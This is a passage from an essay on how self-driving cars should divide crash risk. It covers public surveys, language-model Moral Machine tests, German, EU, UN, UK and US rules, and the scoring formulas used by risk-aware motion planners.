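In all of these dilemmas, the outcomes are certain. Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, asked 1,638 people across two studies about situations where the consequences were only probable or entirely unknown. According to Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?*, the choice was between braking in lane and swerving. People leaned towards the default of staying in lane. This gives some popular support to Lawlor's policy of braking without swerving, under conditions much closer to those a real car faces.

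Answers also depend on whose role people imagine themselves in. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, randomly assigned 325 people, mostly young women, to imagine being the passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The car had to hit either an obstacle, killing its only passenger, or the one, two, five or ten pedestrians on the road. Whatever the number of pedestrians, people who imagined being a pedestrian were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who imagined being the passenger were the least.

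The gap between pedestrians and observers narrowed when five or more lives were at stake, because nearly everyone in both groups would then sacrifice the passenger. Across four experiments, even people in the passenger's role mostly accepted their own death when it would save many others. Mayer and colleagues suspected respondents might just be trying to look good, but they found no sign of this in a fifth experiment that used indirect questions.

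Research in virtual reality has found similar preferences. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen and colleagues had 184 people experience crash dilemmas as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Mayer and colleagues report that the pedestrians in this research favoured sacrificing the passenger, and that both passengers and pedestrians preferred whatever saved the most lives.

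Surveys conflict on whether the car should sacrifice one passenger to save one pedestrian. Mayer and colleagues also describe a study by Frank and others in which most people would make that sacrifice, even when they imagined being the passenger. In Bonnefon's survey, only 23% approved of it. Differences in wording or sample might explain the conflict, but a designer who wanted to follow public opinion in the tunnel case could cite a survey for either manoeuvre.

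People may also prefer that software not make the choice. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) ran one experiment on sacrificing a pedestrian (254 participants) and one on sacrificing the driver (269 participants). In both, participants preferred to leave the decision to a human driver rather than an AI, though a driverless taxi has no human driver.

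### Language models on the same dilemmas

Researchers have also given these dilemmas to language models, partly because companies may build such models into driving systems. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes an early test in which Takemoto turned Moral Machine scenarios into written prompts and gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and a small version of Llama 2. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) later compared 52 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma, with human players. The proprietary models came relatively close to the human pattern, as did open models with more than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

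*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models agree more closely with human preferences, and that the improvement follows a power law. Each tenfold increase in parameters removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining disagreement. The relationship held after the researchers allowed for differences between model families and for whether a model had reasoning capabilities.

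*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) draws on Bonnefon's dilemmas instead. For some questions, the model has to answer as if it were the passenger, in some versions with family members or co-workers in the car. Because a model has no body to protect, its answers in that role can show only how well it imitates people who have one.

Closer agreement with the Moral Machine results may not be desirable, because they include preferences for women over men and executives over homeless people. A model that ignored gender and status would do what nearly all of Bigman and Gray's respondents asked for, yet it would count as further from human preferences. Larger models may also agree more because they have memorized more of what people have written about the experiment, whose data have been public since 2018. These tests measure how well a model predicts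 the average player of one online game, which doesn't establish whether it would judge crashes well.

### What the answers can justify

Awad and colleagues argue for considering public opinion on practical grounds, because people who find the rules repugnant will neither buy driverless cars nor tolerate them on the road. They do not claim that the public should have the final say. For this practical purpose, surveys are most useful for identifying rules that people would reject. For example, a company that programmed its cars to spare executives first could expect justified outrage.

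Surveys are less useful for predicting sales. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) urges caution about early conclusions from surveys like Bonnefon's, which may not reflect the real situation. That situation has since changed, and autonomous vehicles already operate in some American cities (*Goodness behind a wheel*). People who hail a driverless taxi are buying a ride, and the operator chooses the software. Their reluctance to own a car that might sacrifice them may have little effect on whether they take the ride.

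Some researchers want to use survey answers to decide what the car should do, as well as to predict what people will accept. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* quotes the view that an ethical decision-making system "should be based on human decisions made in the same context". Taken literally, this would make cars copy people's prejudices as well as their good sense. Keeling imagines a majority that would run over the poor to save the rich, an example that shows why agreement alone can't make a policy right.

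A moral judgement is better evidence if it survives changes that ought not to matter, such as how the question is worded or whether respondents imagine themselves in the car. The judgement that a car should save several people rather than one does well on this test. It appears in Bonnefon's surveys, in all three of the Moral Machine's clusters, and among people who imagine themselves as the passenger. In Bigman and Gray's first study, equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about the number of people saved. This consistency is some reason to think the judgement is right, although a follower of Taurek could reply that many people may share a mistaken intuition.

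People's preference between saving one passenger and saving one pedestrian is weak in the Moral Machine, changes when researchers reweight the American sample, and depends on which role people imagine themselves in. Designers can't use it to decide which of the two to protect, and it is poor evidence even of what the public would accept.

Most of these surveys also don't ask about the trade-offs a car makes every day, such as how much extra risk to the passenger is acceptable to make a cyclist safer. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* comes closer. It turned people's choices into numerical weights for physical harm, psychological damage, legality, moral responsibility, environmental harm and "fair innings", the idea that everyone is due a reasonable span of life. Physical harm outweighed the other factors so heavily that the study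 had to separate critical from non-critical scenarios to measure the other weights properly. With only 89 participants, the weights are too uncertain to put in a car. But a planning program can use trade-off rates like these, whereas a vote on the tunnel case is no help to it until a crash is unavoidable.

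## What the law requires of the car

Carmakers need official approval before their driverless cars may use public roads. Germany and the European Union include a few sentences about crash dilemmas in their conditions for approval. These rule out some policies that philosophers have defended but leave the tunnel case mostly unresolved.

### Germany's ethics rules and the Act that followed

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a committee to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it, and its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) issued 20 rules, which are advice and not law. Some of them aim to stop dilemmas from arising at all, for instance by having cars drive defensively.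 Three deal with crashes that a car can no longer avoid:

- Rule 7 puts human life first. The car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person.
- Rule 8 holds that nobody can write a standard program for choosing between one life and another, because the choice depends on the particular situation.
- Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age or gender, and forbids offsetting victims against one another. It adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and that people who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

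Rule 7 gives people lexical priority over property. Taken literally, it would require a car to destroy a shopfront to spare someone a bruise. The Ethics Commission recognized that the rule could have bad results if the damaged property were an oil tanker or part of a city's power grid, but kept it because a car can apply it with existing technology and it should work well in most crashes.

Rule 9 seems to contradict itself because it bans offsetting victims against one another but can allow a car to be programmed to minimise their number. The ban follows a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that killing the innocent people on board to save others would treat them as mere instruments. The Ethics Commission thinks advance programming is different because nobody yet knows who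 the victims will be. Such programming could be justified if it reduced every road user's risk equally, much as compulsory vaccination protects everyone in advance although it will harm a few. But the members refused to let a car sacrifice one person in an emergency to save several.

It is hard to permit programs that minimise victims and still ban sacrificing one person to save several. In an emergency, the car only carries out its program, and such a program will sometimes make that sacrifice. The members could not agree on what should happen when several lives are already in danger and the only question is how many the car can save, so they recommended further study.

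Whether a program meets the condition about equal risk also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose cars that always brake in their lane expose people on the pavement to a yearly risk of 1 in a million, and people crossing the road to 10 in a million. If the cars may also swerve to reduce deaths, the risks become 3 and 5 in a million. Swerving then lowers the combined risk but triples the risk to people on the pavement. If human drivers had exposed the two groups to risks of 8 and 20 in a million, both groups would be safer with either program. Even then, the risks would not fall by equal amounts, and hardly any safety measure could meet such a strict condition. Requiring only that nobody's risk goes up would be more workable, but the designer would still have to choose what to compare the program with.

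Germany put part of this into law in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act covers vehicles that drive themselves, with nobody at the wheel, in areas approved for the purpose. Under the government's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), such a vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system that

The law requires the car to be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If it must harm one legal interest or another, it must take account of their importance and give the highest priority to protecting human life. If it must endanger one human life or another, it must give no further weight to personal characteristics.

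Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, lists the same three requirements for the Act itself. They include the ban on ranking people by personal features, but not the ban on offsetting victims or the protection of people who are not involved. Clause (b) is also narrower than Rule 7, because it gives the highest priority only to life, while Rule 7 covers every injury to a person. The Act therefore leaves more freedom when the choice is between a bruise and a burning building.

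The bill also requires the vehicle's keeper to store data whenever the car is in an accident or near-accident, or swerves unexpectedly. The data would help an investigator check what the car did, but the listed items, such as speed and position, would not show how the software had compared the people at risk.

### Inside and outside the car in EU law

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated driving systems in the European Union. The system must brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions, and must minimise risks to its occupants and other road users. If it cannot avoid putting one life or another at risk, it may not give people different weight based on personal characteristics. The wording of this last rule is almost identical to clause (c) of the German Act.

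The next sentence, which has no counterpart in section 1e, requires that the protection of people outside the vehicle not be "subordinated" to the protection of people inside. That rules out the policy people thought Mercedes had announced in 2016, and an ethical knob with an egoistic setting. A car that always favoured pedestrians would comply with this rule, although it might break the requirement to minimise risks to its occupants.

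An approval authority would have to test a car in both the tunnel case and Nyholm's obstacle case to detect a passenger-first rule. In the tunnel case, a car that always protects its passenger would hit the child, but so would a car that stays in its lane on principle. In the obstacle case, the passenger-first car would escape onto the pavement, while the other would stay on the road.

The European Commission also wants emergency manoeuvres to take account of how vulnerable the road users are. This clearly matters when the car must endanger either a cyclist or someone protected by an airbag. It is less clear how the car should treat an 80-year-old pedestrian, who is more likely to die from a given impact than a 20-year-old. Using his age to estimate his risk would arguably mean weighting people by a personal characteristic, but ignoring it would underestimate his vulnerability. A cautious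 designer would have the car consider only whether someone is on foot, on a bicycle or in a vehicle. Hölzer notes that current systems cannot reliably detect age.

Hölzer also points out that a car can put some people at greater risk even if nobody designed it to weight them differently. Children are smaller, so sensors have more trouble detecting them, and software trained on few examples of a group may recognise its members less well. A ban on weighting might not cover a car that brakes later for children because it detects them later. Hölzer thinks policymakers have to decide how much of this inequality is acceptable, since engineers can reduce it but not remove it.

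The general safety standard might not reveal an increased risk to one group of road users. A risk is "unreasonable" under the regulation if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a human driver in comparable conditions. Suppose 60 occupants and 40 cyclists would die with human drivers, compared with 20 occupants and 50 cyclists with automated cars. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, so the automated cars would meet the standard even though more cyclists would die. The manufacturer would need a separate target for cyclists to prevent this.

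*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left the requirements about crash dilemmas unchanged. The EU scheme had previously limited each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. The amendment clears the way for unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking and adds technical requirements for it. These cars park themselves at very low speed, where a choice between two deaths is very unlikely.

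### United Nations, British and American rules

A United Nations regulation comes closest to telling the car which manoeuvre to choose. Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car but may ask a person to take over. According to Hölzer, it allows the car to swerve only if

1. swerving is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking;
2. it does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path; and
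3. it does not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably hard.

The regulation was written for motorway-type roads closed to pedestrians, so it was not meant for the tunnel case. Countries have also been negotiating a broader UN regulation on automated driving systems. The European Commission described the UN framework as still "evolving" in March 2026, and changed several of its own definitions to stay consistent with it.

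Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard but no rule for dilemmas. It requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. This standard helps with ordinary driving, since a careful and competent driver brakes early for a child near the road. It helps much less in the tunnel dilemma, because two careful and competent drivers could disagree about whether to hit the wall.

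The United States appears to have no federal or state rule on whom a car should protect. Federal safety standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights, while state laws on driverless cars deal mainly with permits, insurance, traffic law and stopping safely after a fault. The federal regulator's voluntary guidance of 2016 asked companies how their cars would resolve ethical conflicts, but its 2017 replacement dropped the question. American companies therefore have to work from general duties of care, and they may not learn whether a manoeuvre counts as reasonable until a jury decides.

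### Three crashes under these rules

The table shows what the German, EU and UN rules each seem to require in three hypothetical crashes. In the first, braking will kill one pedestrian and swerving will kill the car's only passenger. The second is the same, except that braking will kill three pedestrians. In the third, braking leaves a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a pedestrian, while swerving will certainly break the passenger's wrist. The table applies the UN conditions as if they covered city streets.

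| Crash | German section 1e | EU regulation | UN conditions for swerving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passenger, one pedestrian | Either | Either, but not because the passenger comes first | Brake |
| One passenger, three pedestrians | Probably swerve | Probably swerve | Brake, unless only the total risk matters |
| Certain broken wrist, small chance of death | Swerve, if a small chance counts | Unclear | Brake, unless only the total risk matters |

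In the first crash, the two lives count equally and someone will die either way, so a duty to reduce harm gives no answer. The car could stay in its lane or choose at random. The Ethics Commission's report offers support for both braking and swerving. It rejects any duty on a car's user to sacrifice his own life for others, which favours braking. But it also forbids those involved in a traffic risk to sacrifice people who are not, which favours swerving if a pedestrian is uninvolved. The report does not specify who counts as uninvolved. A man asleep in his garden surely does, but someone crossing the road is taking part in traffic, although she creates hardly any of the danger.

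If there are three pedestrians, a car designed to reduce harm should presumably swerve, and neither section 1e nor the EU regulation forbids counting lives. In Germany, however, a designer could not safely assume that counting lives is therefore allowed. The passenger is safe unless the car swerves, so swerving looks like sacrificing one person to save several, which the Ethics Commission ruled out. A German court might reach the same conclusion by interpreting section 1e in light of the airliner judgment.

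If the UN conditions require a swerve to be at least as safe as braking for the occupants and, separately, for everyone else, the car brakes. If only the combined risk matters, the car may swerve, because swerving would kill one person instead of three and the car would hit a wall rather than another road user.

If protecting life has the highest priority whatever the probability, then in the third crash the German Act requires the car to break the passenger's wrist even if the pedestrian's risk of death is one in a billion. A designer might reply that clause (b) concerns unavoidable harm to one interest or another, and that a remote chance of death is not yet harm. The German wording partly supports this, because clause (b) refers to harming (*Schädigung*) and clause (c) to endangering (*Gefährdung*). But on that reading, clause (b) would not cover the most common kind of choice, between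 a probable minor injury and an improbable grave one.

A trade-off rate would give a definite answer. If a broken wrist counts as one two-hundredth of a death (an invented rate), the car should swerve only when the pedestrian's risk exceeds 1 in 200, so here it should brake. None of the three sets of rules supplies such a rate, or a factor like the one in Britain's test of gross disproportion. The EU regulation limits the duty to avoid collisions to those that are reasonably foreseeable, which might excuse a car for disregarding very remote risks, but it gives no figure. According to Hölzer, any meaningful legislation has to address how much probabilities matter and how to weigh injuries of different severity.

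### Six rules, or just brake

In their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair propose rules that go further than the present law. As Hölzer summarises them, a car should

- reduce risk, which is the overarching principle;
- put humans before other considerations;
- disregard personal characteristics;
- save the greatest number;
- respect traffic rules; and
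- limit active interference and deliberate killing as far as possible.

Paulo and Kirchmair do not want experts to settle such rules alone. They adapt a method in which a policy has more support the better it fits both public preferences and established moral theories. If these leave the matter unclear, they use human rights to decide. In their example, surveys disagree about whether to favour the young, a follower of Kant would ignore age, and a utilitarian might save the younger person because she has more years ahead of her. Under the human right to equality, the car should then ignore age.

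The method works less well when no option violates anyone's rights in particular. Both manoeuvres in the tunnel endanger a life, and the passenger and the child have an equal right to life. Hölzer argues more generally that human rights may exclude some options without identifying a single correct one.

Saving the greatest number can also conflict with limiting deliberate killing. Paulo and Kirchmair imagine an empty self-driving car whose brakes have failed as it approaches five pedestrians. The only way to stop it is to steer a tiny automated car, with one person inside, into its path. They think this would be wrong, although a car may swerve to hit fewer people. The person in the tiny car would be a means of saving the others, much like Keeling's motorcyclist. So the rule about saving the greatest number has an exception, and a programmer would need to know exactly which cases it covers.

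They accept that "regulation needs to talk to code", and call for rules that are precise enough for machines but still leave engineers some freedom. They also insist that probabilities matter, but Hölzer notes that earlier in the book they defend trolley cases by setting probabilities aside, and that they never explain how a car should balance the two. The six rules would therefore give little help to anyone programming a car for the third crash.

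Hölzer proposes braking as the default in every crash. A car that swerves may hit someone it has not detected, and other drivers may react unpredictably. If it leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or strike an obstacle. Current systems cannot always tell how many people are in front of them, so a rule about saving the greatest number is hard to apply. He also argues that most real dilemmas would begin with someone breaking a traffic rule, and he questions weighing the lives of law-abiding people against those of the people who caused the danger.

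He works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote as a doctoral student and presents the views as his own. A braking rule would suit a manufacturer because it is easier to build and to defend in court. That does not weaken his technical points, which are strong in the case of a car that would have to leave the road.

The arguments for always braking are weaker when the car has a clear escape route. Suppose braking leaves a 60% chance of killing a pedestrian, and the car estimates a 5% chance of killing anyone if it moves into an empty lane. Even if the true risk of swerving were 35%, it would be much safer than braking. Uncertainty justifies requiring that swerving be safer by some margin, like the margin that keeps a rescue robot from turning back and forth, but it does not show that braking is always best. The UN conditions would let the car change lanes here.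 Hölzer seems to allow this too, since he recommends braking until cars can manage the uncertainty adequately.

This makes his rule more temporary than Lawlor's policy of not swerving into others, which rests on how responsibilities are distributed and would still apply if sensors improved. Hölzer offers one argument that doesn't depend on technology. Nobody has found a widely accepted explanation of why people may redirect a trolley but may not push a man in front of it, and he thinks one option is to give up the view that redirecting is permissible. He points out that Judith Jarvis Thomson, the philosopher who named the trolley problem, eventually did so. But she changed her mind about a bystander at a switch, who isn't driving the trolley. A driverless car is about to hit the pedestrian itself, so it is closer to the trolley's driver.

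### The driver's excuse and the programmer's decision

A court might excuse a human driver for a manoeuvre but not the programmer who chose it in advance. German criminal law separates the question of whether an act is unlawful from whether the person is to blame for it. In the Ethics Commission's view, a driver who kills someone in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully, but not necessarily culpably. The German Criminal Code excuses people who break the law to avert an otherwise unavoidable danger to their own life or that of someone close to them, unless they could be expected to accept the danger. A court can consider the driver's fear and whether, for example, his daughter was in the car.

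The programmer cannot use that excuse, because she is not in danger and has never met the passenger. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018) reports that Patrick Lin told a forum that programmed decisions are premeditated, and that law and ethics treat premeditated decisions differently. His example is a car that must swerve into either a small vehicle or a large one. A driver who picks one in a panic has made a single bad choice, whereas a program that always picks the same kind of vehicle systematically puts the people in those vehicles at greater risk.

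The programmer decides in advance, so she has to show that her decision was justified and cannot ask a court to excuse it as an understandable reaction. But she also does not know who will be hurt, so she can argue that the program lowered everyone's risk, including the victim's. A driver who chose to hit a particular person cannot say this. The argument fails if some people, such as those who only use the pavement, faced a higher risk than they would have under another reasonable program.

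The Ethics Commission adds that manufacturers should not be liable if they have done everything reasonable to make their systems safe. It compares collision-avoidance systems with airbags. If an airbag inflates wrongly and kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it took every reasonable step to minimise the risk. The comparison fits a car that fails to detect a pedestrian, but it fits a deliberate swerve less well, because the airbag has malfunctioned while the swerving car has done what its designers intended. The manufacturer would have to defend its policy of swerving, and would be in a much better position if a regulator had approved that policy beforehand.

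A program also takes away a choice that a human driver has. The Ethics Commission describes a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could decide to go over the cliff rather than risk killing them. If a programmer makes that decision for him, it may be the right one, but the commission's members worried that people would lose their autonomy in matters of life and death. Their worry supports letting passengers volunteer for more risk, as Nyholm suggests. The EU ban on giving people outside the car lower priority than its passengers would allow this.

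A manufacturer's responsibility may also begin before any emergency. Lin gives the example of a navigation program that sends a car through a residential street because the route is faster, even though it has more junctions and children playing nearby. If the car hit someone, he argues, the manufacturer could be responsible for choosing the more dangerous route.

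## How driving software divides risk among people

A driverless car divides risk among people long before any emergency, through its speed and its position in the lane. A program called a motion planner chooses both several times a second. For example, on a narrow street with a pedestrian at the kerb on the right and oncoming traffic on the left, the car's position affects the risk to the pedestrian and to the people in the oncoming vehicles.

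1. The software turns readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed.
2. It predicts where each object could be over the next few seconds and how likely each position is. The pedestrian will probably stay where she is, but she may step out.
3. It generates many candidate trajectories, each of which specifies where the car will be at every moment of those few seconds.
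4. It gives each trajectory a score that combines danger, delay and discomfort.
5. The car follows the first fraction of a second of the trajectory with the best score, and the cycle starts again with new readings.

The software trades off risk between people at step 4. Moving 30 centimetres to the left makes the pedestrian safer and the passenger less safe. Since each trajectory gets a single score, the scoring formula determines how much one person's risk counts against another's, even if the programmer never thought about it. If every collision had the same penalty, for example, knocking the pedestrian down would count as no worse than scraping a wing mirror.

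IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a notice from an ethics institute in Munich, gives braking and following distance as everyday examples of decisions that divide risk among people. Each decision matters very little by itself, but the risks add up across a fleet, as they do across the delivery robot's runs.

### Probability times severity

Planners that consider people's safety explicitly usually define the risk to a person as the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity for that person. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, measure severity from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). They start with how abruptly a collision would change each party's speed:

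speed change of A = closing speed × mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B).

If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 36 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. Geisslinger and colleagues convert this speed change into a chance of serious injury using S-shaped curves fitted to American crash records, one for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists.

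The chance of a collision varies from moment to moment along a trajectory. The planner uses the highest of these chances rather than their sum, because they mostly concern the same possible collision. If the pedestrian has a 1% chance of being in the car's way at each of ten successive moments, she does not necessarily have a 10% chance of being hit.

### Two trajectories

Suppose the planner must choose between two remaining trajectories. Trajectory A keeps the car near the kerb, with a 2% chance of hitting the pedestrian at a severity of 0.5. Trajectory B moves the car to the left, which cuts the chance of hitting her to 0.8% but creates a 7% chance of a glancing collision with an oncoming car, at a severity of 0.1 for the passenger. (Real probabilities would be far smaller, and the example leaves out the people in the other car.) The pedestrian's risk is 0.010 under A and 0.004 under B,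 while the passenger's is 0 under A and 0.007 under B.

| Rule | Trajectory A | Trajectory B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk | 0.010 | 0.011 | A |
| Lowest risk to the passenger | 0 | 0.007 | A |
| Maximin: lowest risk for the worst-off person | 0.010 | 0.007 | B |
| No one's risk above 0.008 | Breaks the cap | Allowed | B |

Minimising total risk picks A, although A puts all the risk on the pedestrian, who gains nothing from the journey. It would pick B if the pedestrian's risk were given more than seven-sixths the weight of the passenger's. A cap of 0.008 gives a clear answer, but a cap of 0.005 would rule out both trajectories, so the planner would need another rule.

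A car programmed to minimise total risk and one programmed to protect only its passenger would both choose A. An observer could tell them apart only by seeing them in other situations or reading the scoring formula.

### Goodall's case for risk management

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, thinks discussions of driverless cars should move on from trolley cases to decisions like this one. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), he grants that trolley cases reveal people's intuitions and can expose faults in a proposed rule. But they usually allow only two options and make the outcomes certain. In the tunnel case, for example, a real car could swerve as far as it can without touching the wall, and the child might move just enough to survive.

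The car's perception is also uncertain. In one of Goodall's examples, the car estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, and a 70% chance that the pedestrian, if there, will run into the road. It estimates a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. The chance that someone runs out is therefore 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, while the chance of a vehicle in the blind spot is 2%. If each would lead to a collision, changing lanes has the lower expected harm unless hitting the vehicle would be more than about 30 times as bad as hitting the pedestrian.

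Risk management assigns a magnitude to each bad outcome and compares the expected harm of each option. Goodall argues that investigators could trace the calculation after a crash, and that engineers could adjust the magnitudes if the car behaved badly. The method always yields an action, whereas strict rules can conflict. He describes a proposed ranking under which a car avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Such a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle, even if braking would lead to a much milder collision.

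The arithmetic still depends on moral choices. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, calls severity the most morally difficult part of the formula. In his example, a bus veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past. Squeezing past will probably fail, and an off-centre crash would injure people more than a head-on one. Suppose the expected severities are as follows (the numbers are invented):

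| Manoeuvre | Car's passenger | People on the bus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive off the bridge | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Hit the bus head-on | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Try to squeeze past | 6.3 | 3.6 | 9.9 |

A rule that minimises total harm sends the car off the bridge, while a rule that counts only harm to its passenger makes it hit the bus. If the bus were nearly empty and the head-on crash had a severity of only 1 for the people on it, the car would hit the bus under either rule. The car would therefore need an estimate of how many people were on the bus, and a rule for how much they count.

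Some philosophers doubt that a car needs any such calculation in an emergency. Davnall, in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, argues from vehicle dynamics that an emergency stop is the best response in all such cases. Even if that is right, the software must still set how much room the car leaves the pedestrian at the kerb when no emergency stop is needed.

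Goodall also criticises simple risk management for weighting all risks in proportion to their probability. He suggests giving a life much more weight as death becomes more likely. Squaring each person's risk is one way to give high risks extra weight. In the two-trajectory example, the squares add up to 0.000100 for A and 0.000065 for B, so the planner would choose B, which spreads the risk.

### A planner with five principles

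The planner built by Geisslinger and colleagues uses five principles: a cap on risk, lowest total risk, equality, maximin and responsibility. It applies the cap first. If overtaking a cyclist would put someone above the maximum acceptable risk, the car stays behind the cyclist as long as it has an acceptable alternative. The planner scores acceptable trajectories by adding together risk, delay and discomfort. If no trajectory is acceptable, it scores them on risk alone. Risk therefore has lexical priority over travel time only in an emergency.

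The cost of risk is a weighted sum of

- the average risk per person;
- the average difference between any two people's risks;
- the greatest severity anyone could suffer, raised to a power; and
- a deduction for people who are responsible for the danger.

The third term is a kind of maximin based only on severity, not probability. It is the same for A and B, because the worst outcome of either is hitting the pedestrian at a severity of 0.5. The rule that favored B in the table was based on risk instead.

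Responsibility can come from breaking a traffic rule, driving a heavy vehicle, or having room to avoid a collision, as the rear driver usually does in a rear-end crash. If the pedestrian steps out illegally and the planner assigns her a responsibility of 0.3, it subtracts 30% of her risk. This deduction has to be divided by the number of people, as total risk is, but the printed formula omits that step. Taken literally, the formula could reward the car in a scene with five people for endangering anyone whose responsibility was above one-fifth. The omission may be just a slip, since Geisslinger and colleagues say the planner never tries to raise such a person's risk without some benefit.

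Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They tested all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and highways. They weighted its principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated traffic did not react to the car.

The researchers then looked at the 100 highest risks for each group and described the changes in words and charts, without percentages. Both planners that accounted for risk reduced it for every group compared with the standard planner. Pedestrians and cyclists faced much lower risks with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the risk to the car's occupants was similar or slightly higher. Any increase in the occupants' risk was therefore smaller than the reduction for pedestrians and cyclists.

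The simulated crashes support this less clearly, because total harm to road users outside the car was similar with the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the small number of crashes and to errors in the risk estimates. TUM (2023), the university where they developed the planner, announced that it would test the software on the road in a research vehicle.

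### When equality makes someone worse off

The equality principle can conflict with the aim of reducing risk. Suppose the pedestrian's risk is 0.010 on either of two trajectories, while the passenger's is 0.002 on the first and 0.010 on the second. The first has an average risk of 0.006 and a difference of 0.008, which add up to 0.014. The second has an average of 0.010 and no difference, so its total is 0.010. If the planner weights the average and the difference equally, and nothing else distinguishes the trajectories, it picks the second, although this makes the passenger's risk five times as high and doesn't reduce the pedestrian's.

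To prevent this, the designer has to give equality less than half the weight of average risk. In the two-trajectory example, if the other terms are equal, the planner chooses B once equality has more than one-fourteenth the weight of average risk. Giving equality one-quarter the weight of average risk would therefore protect the pedestrian in that example without needlessly making the passenger worse off in this one.

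*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports a related objection by Kirchmair and Paulo, who say that some of the planner's principles are taken out of context and may directly oppose each other. A weighted sum can settle conflicts between principles, so conflict is not a fault in itself. But somebody has to test what the weights do when the principles conflict, and equal weights fail that test.

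### Risk as other road users see it

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the planner estimates every risk from the car's own information. Suppose the car overtakes a slower vehicle through that vehicle's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The planner can predict exactly where both vehicles will go, so it rates the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver has no warning. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do.

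Researchers tested three settings for driving software in 683 simulated scenarios, mostly at T-junctions. The egoistic setting counted only the risk to the car, the altruistic setting counted only the risk to other people, and the collective setting counted both equally. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic setting had the highest total risk because it increased the car's own risk so much.

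Under the collective setting, the car accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when other drivers could predict its movements well. When they could not, it yielded, slowing down and merging into a larger gap behind both vehicles.

These results depend on levels of uncertainty that Tolksdorf and colleagues set by hand, since models of what other drivers expect are still at an early stage. The simulated drivers didn't react to the car, so none of them braked or swerved in surprise. This is a serious limitation, because such reactions are a main reason to care whether drivers can predict the car. The scenarios also involve mainly other vehicles, so the percentages are weak evidence about pedestrians.

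The trade-off is easy to inspect because the formula gives everyone's risk the same weight and uses one more number to weigh risk against progress along the route.

### Planners that learn

A learned planner uses a neural network trained to drive by reinforcement learning, with rewards and penalties that the designer sets. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained one on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes and tested it on 75 others. They took their severity formula and three of their principles from Geisslinger and colleagues. They also limited the risk cost that the planner could build up during training. The table compares an ethical version with a selfish one that counted only the car's own risk.

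| Limit during training | Car's risk, selfish | Car's risk, ethical | Others' risk, selfish | Others' risk, ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.099 | 0.071 |
| 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.157 | 0.088 |
| 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.099 |

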